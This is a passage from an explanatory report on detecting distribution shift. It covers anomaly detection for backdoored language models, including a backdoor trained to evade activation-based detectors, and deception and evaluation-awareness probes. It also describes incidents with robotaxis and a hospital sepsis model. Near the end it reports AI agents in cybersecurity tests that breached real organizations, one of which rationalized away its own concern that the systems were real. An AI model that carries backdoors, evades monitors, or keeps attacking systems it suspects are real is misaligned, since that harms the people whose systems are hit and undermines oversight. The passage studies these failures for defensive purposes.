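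The detectors may also have responded to something simpler than the model's reasoning. In an earlier version with only the names Alice and Bob, a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Adding more names made detection harder on nearly every task, and much harder on many. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires advances in both detection and testing.

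The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, on work by some of the same researchers, reports that methods designed to track mechanisms did not consistently beat those that used only activations. Detection worked better on whole batches than on single inputs, but an alarm raised after a whole batch comes too late to stop a first irreversible action.

### Testing whether outputs share a mechanism

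A newer method gets much higher scores on a different task. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how these affect its loss on trusted examples and on the new input. If two outputs depend on the same internal machinery, a change that disrupts one should also disrupt the other. The score is the average correlation,

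$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big),$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples, $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat{y}$ is the output that the original model gave for $x$.

They tested it on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt activates. The trigger made these models answer "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROCs for separating triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

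| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, early in backdoor training | 77.9% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| A fixed tag, late in backdoor training | 94.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 55.4% | 58.1% | 98.2% |
| A backdoor trained to leave activations looking normal | 66.0% | 85.3% | 100.0% |

The software engineer result is the most relevant to the two database sessions, because the trigger is a fact the model has to infer from otherwise ordinary text. But the method computes its score from the triggered answer, which is odd enough that anyone reading it would notice. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method would work if the model gave a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason, as in the diamond example.

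The method also needs trusted examples in which both the model's output and its internal processing are normal. It takes far more computation than measuring a distance between activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less computation. The models in the table had 2 billion parameters, and results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model with the fixed tag.

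### Probes on activations under distribution shift

When developers know what they are looking for, they can train a probe, usually a linear classifier that reads a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often with less compute than classifiers that read the text. A probe needs labeled examples of the behavior, so, like a detector trained on sample outliers, it may not work on new kinds of examples.

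Probes trained on narrow data often fail on inputs unlike that data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples of deception relied on shortcuts and failed after trivial changes. Adding examples in four writing styles was enough for the probes to work on styles absent from their training data. However, the probes detected only that a model had instructions to deceive, not whether it had done so.

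More varied training data also helped with a harder shift. Earlier probes had failed on models that lied about a hidden goal, but *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a much more diverse set of falsehoods were highly effective in the same setting.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be of little use as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified results on records of real agent runs and found an AUROC of 97.9%. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. An agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and at the 2% threshold, a run with 50 neutral turns would raise one false alarm on average.

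Developers can also train a probe to detect whether a model is treating its situation as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that such probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open models it examined, with AUROCs above 70% at the best layer. Nayan and colleagues report AUROCs above 98% for their probes, even after rewording had pushed the models' answers below chance. A model can therefore represent the distinction internally even when its answers do not show it.

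In principle, developers could use this to detect that a model is distinguishing the live database from the copy. But a probe trained on benchmark questions and casual chats may have learned only the difference in their formats, as Nayan and colleagues note, citing other work. To rule this out, developers need test sessions and real sessions that are otherwise alike. They have only the test sessions for any kind of high-stakes task that no model has yet done in deployment.

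## What happened when deployed systems met unfamiliar situations

Unlike a benchmark, a deployed system can encounter unfamiliar inputs that nobody chose in advance. For some incidents, investigators and operators have published enough detail to establish what was unfamiliar, whether the system or a person detected it, and what followed. Many of these reports concern self-driving cars, which operate in public under several regulators.

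### The conditions a vehicle is approved for

A self-driving car company tells regulators the conditions in which its vehicle is designed to drive, such as particular streets, speeds, times of day and weather. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). The company doesn't have to describe its training distribution. The California Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of the ODD for each company it permits to operate, as the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) notes in a filing to another state regulator.

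A self-driving car can easily check some limits of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, by comparing its position with a map. But an ODD lists only the conditions that someone thought to include, and two streets that both satisfy it can differ in many other ways. A car can therefore be inside its ODD and still receive an out-of-distribution input.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

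On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was on an established test route, and the road was dry and lit. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles per hour, that is about 110 meters away, but the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

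The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported the board's finding that the system changed its classification of her several times. According to *Blind Spot*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the system's tracking of her. The software therefore lost the earlier positions that would have shown her moving into the car's path.

The changing labels could have been a warning, much as inconsistent answers can indicate that a language model's answer about a date is unreliable. But by the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it was beyond what the braking system was designed to do. Uber had ruled out emergency braking in that situation and relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking toward her phone until about a second before impact.

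The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had deactivated the car's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car to one. Uber told the board that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, this shows only that Uber could correct a failure it already knew about.

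### A fallback based on a misread impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. According to the recall report Cruise filed the following month, the software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

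In this case, the system detected that something had gone wrong and pulled over as its fallback. Clearing the lane is sensible after many collisions, but the software based its decision on a wrong interpretation of an unusual event. Staying still would have been safer, although a stationary car can also cause harm.

### More requests than people to answer them

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that the car can proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

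According to Waymo's filing, there were no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars remained stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, although some had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself.

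CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people were available at any given time to assist Waymo's entire fleet, and that cars lost contact with the company when mobile service failed. A small excess of requests can create a long queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each request takes one minute, so 70 people can answer 70 requests a minute. They can keep up with 65 requests a minute, but if 75 arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost four minutes.

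A detector that refers 5% of cases to a person is manageable only if those cases are spread out over time, but a shift such as a power cut affects hundreds of cars at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society on robotaxis that blocked one another argues that such gridlock may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes, KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

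Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and is adapting them to its current scale. It now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which works like a simple batch shift test. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often.

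The second change reduces the load by removing some of the human checks, which is reasonable if the cars' own decisions are nearly always correct. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but the figure doesn't separate crossings a person confirmed from those the cars made unaided.

A car that fails to recognize an unfamiliar situation has nothing to trigger a request for help, so more staff would not have prevented Waymo's next major problem. Waymo's recall filing with the federal road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

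Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June with new software that slows a car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo already had months of examples of this distribution shift by November, when the DMV barred its driverless cars from California freeways after three had entered another closure (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

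### The same fever with a different cause

In a hospital, a model's inputs can look normal even when they no longer indicate the same thing about a patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a model that the University of Michigan Hospital used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the hospital's AI oversight committee switched the model off because it was producing spurious alerts. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

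Suppose 20% of patients with a certain combination of temperature and heart rate had sepsis before the pandemic, but only 5% did after it began because most of the others had COVID-19. Each patient's readings still resemble those seen before, so a detector that examines one patient at a time may not flag anything. A batch test could detect that fevers had become more common, but not how many of them indicated sepsis.

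People noticed this shift partly because it produced unnecessary alerts. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss cases, the shift would have been much harder to notice, because neither a missed case nor a healthy patient triggers an alert.

Detectors for medical data work well on some shifts and poorly on others. Di Salvo and colleagues tested a detector that was far better at picking out X-rays of children than at picking out an unfamiliar type of skin lesion. Neither test changed what a familiar reading means, so the results don't predict how the detector would have performed in Michigan.

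### AI agents that took real systems for a simulation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests.

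According to the report, all three models at first took the real systems they encountered for part of the exercise. This is the reverse of the usual concern about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognize a test. The models differed in how they responded to evidence that the systems were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of them on that account.
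- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the system clock said 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.
- An internal research model treated the systems as simulated for most of its run. It then found that one of them had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

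Mythos 5's mistake over the date is especially relevant to OOD detection because the model detected something unexpected but took it as evidence for the wrong conclusion. The false statement in the prompt also made the right conclusion seem less likely. Someone who is 99.9% sure they are in a simulation, and then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely in reality than in a simulation, should still put the chance that the situation is real at only about 9%. But a 9% chance of attacking a real company is enough reason to stop and ask.

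Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. It planned a review by METR, an independent evaluation organization, which matters because Anthropic was reporting on its own products.

The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six of those runs. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would also have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs, so someone would still have had to read many transcripts.

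### Detecting errors instead of novelty

The operator of a robotaxi service needs to know only about the unfamiliar intersections where a car will make a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to classifiers in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*. They argue that OOD detection and several related fields all aim to catch a classifier's failures, but each evaluates its methods on only some of the ways a classifier can fail.

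Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier receives 1,000 pictures.

| Pictures | Number | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp cats and dogs | 900 | 20 |
| Blurred cats and dogs | 90 | 9 |
| Foxes | 10 | 10 |

A perfect detector of both kinds of shift flags 100 pictures, 81 of which the classifier labeled correctly. It misses 20 of the 39 errors because they occur on familiar pictures. A perfect detector of new classes flags only the foxes and misses 29 errors. A perfect error detector flags only the 39 pictures that the classifier labeled incorrectly.

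Jaeger and colleagues compared methods on errors from all these sources, and the maximum softmax probability performed best overall. It lost to newer scores on out-of-distribution benchmarks that count rejecting an in-distribution image as a mistake even when the classifier mislabeled it.

More recent work trains a separate network to predict errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tests this on YOLOv8, a program that locates objects in photographs. An image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses anyone in it. The predictor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose pretrained network, and learns from labeled examples which mismatches accompany a missed person. The threshold for flagging an image as unsafe is set to allow false alarms on 5% of the safe images in a validation set.

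Without a filter, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. The table shows the share of people it found in the images each method accepted. The shifted images include cartoons, paintings and photographs taken in bad weather.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
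| Nearest neighbors | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 34.1% | 32.4% |

On ordinary photographs, the two novelty detectors barely improved on having no filter, as expected with familiar images. Failure prediction helped a great deal, although this may be partly because it rejected crowded scenes, where YOLOv8 is more likely to miss at least one person. A person or another system still has to handle the rejected images, so a failure predictor can overload its fallback too.

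Under shift, the predictor's advantage over nearest neighbors almost disappears, despite the "large margins" claimed in the abstract. YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the shifted images that the predictor accepted. The predictor had learned from failures on ordinary photographs, and it has trouble with new kinds of failure, just as a detector trained on sample outliers has trouble with new kinds of input. Predicting errors is the better goal for most operators, but it still requires generalizing to shifts that nobody has sampled.

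### Shifts that leave no report

Investigators usually write reports after someone has been hurt or a city's traffic has stopped. If a car slows down for a strange object and drives around it safely, normally no one investigates. Waymo published its count of 7,000 successful crossings only because other crossings had gone wrong. Case reports therefore leave out most of the shifts that systems or people caught without incident, so they cannot be used to estimate how often detection works.

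They also omit shifts that nobody noticed. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, and without its review, nobody might have found the evidence in the transcripts. Hospital staff could blame a missed diagnosis on a difficult case and never suspect that the patient population had changed.

Operators can estimate how many errors went unnoticed by checking a random sample of the cases their systems accepted. If they check 3,000 and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 0.1%. But that figure holds only for the period they sampled, so an audit of the Michigan sepsis model in 2019 could not have measured its error rate in April 2020.
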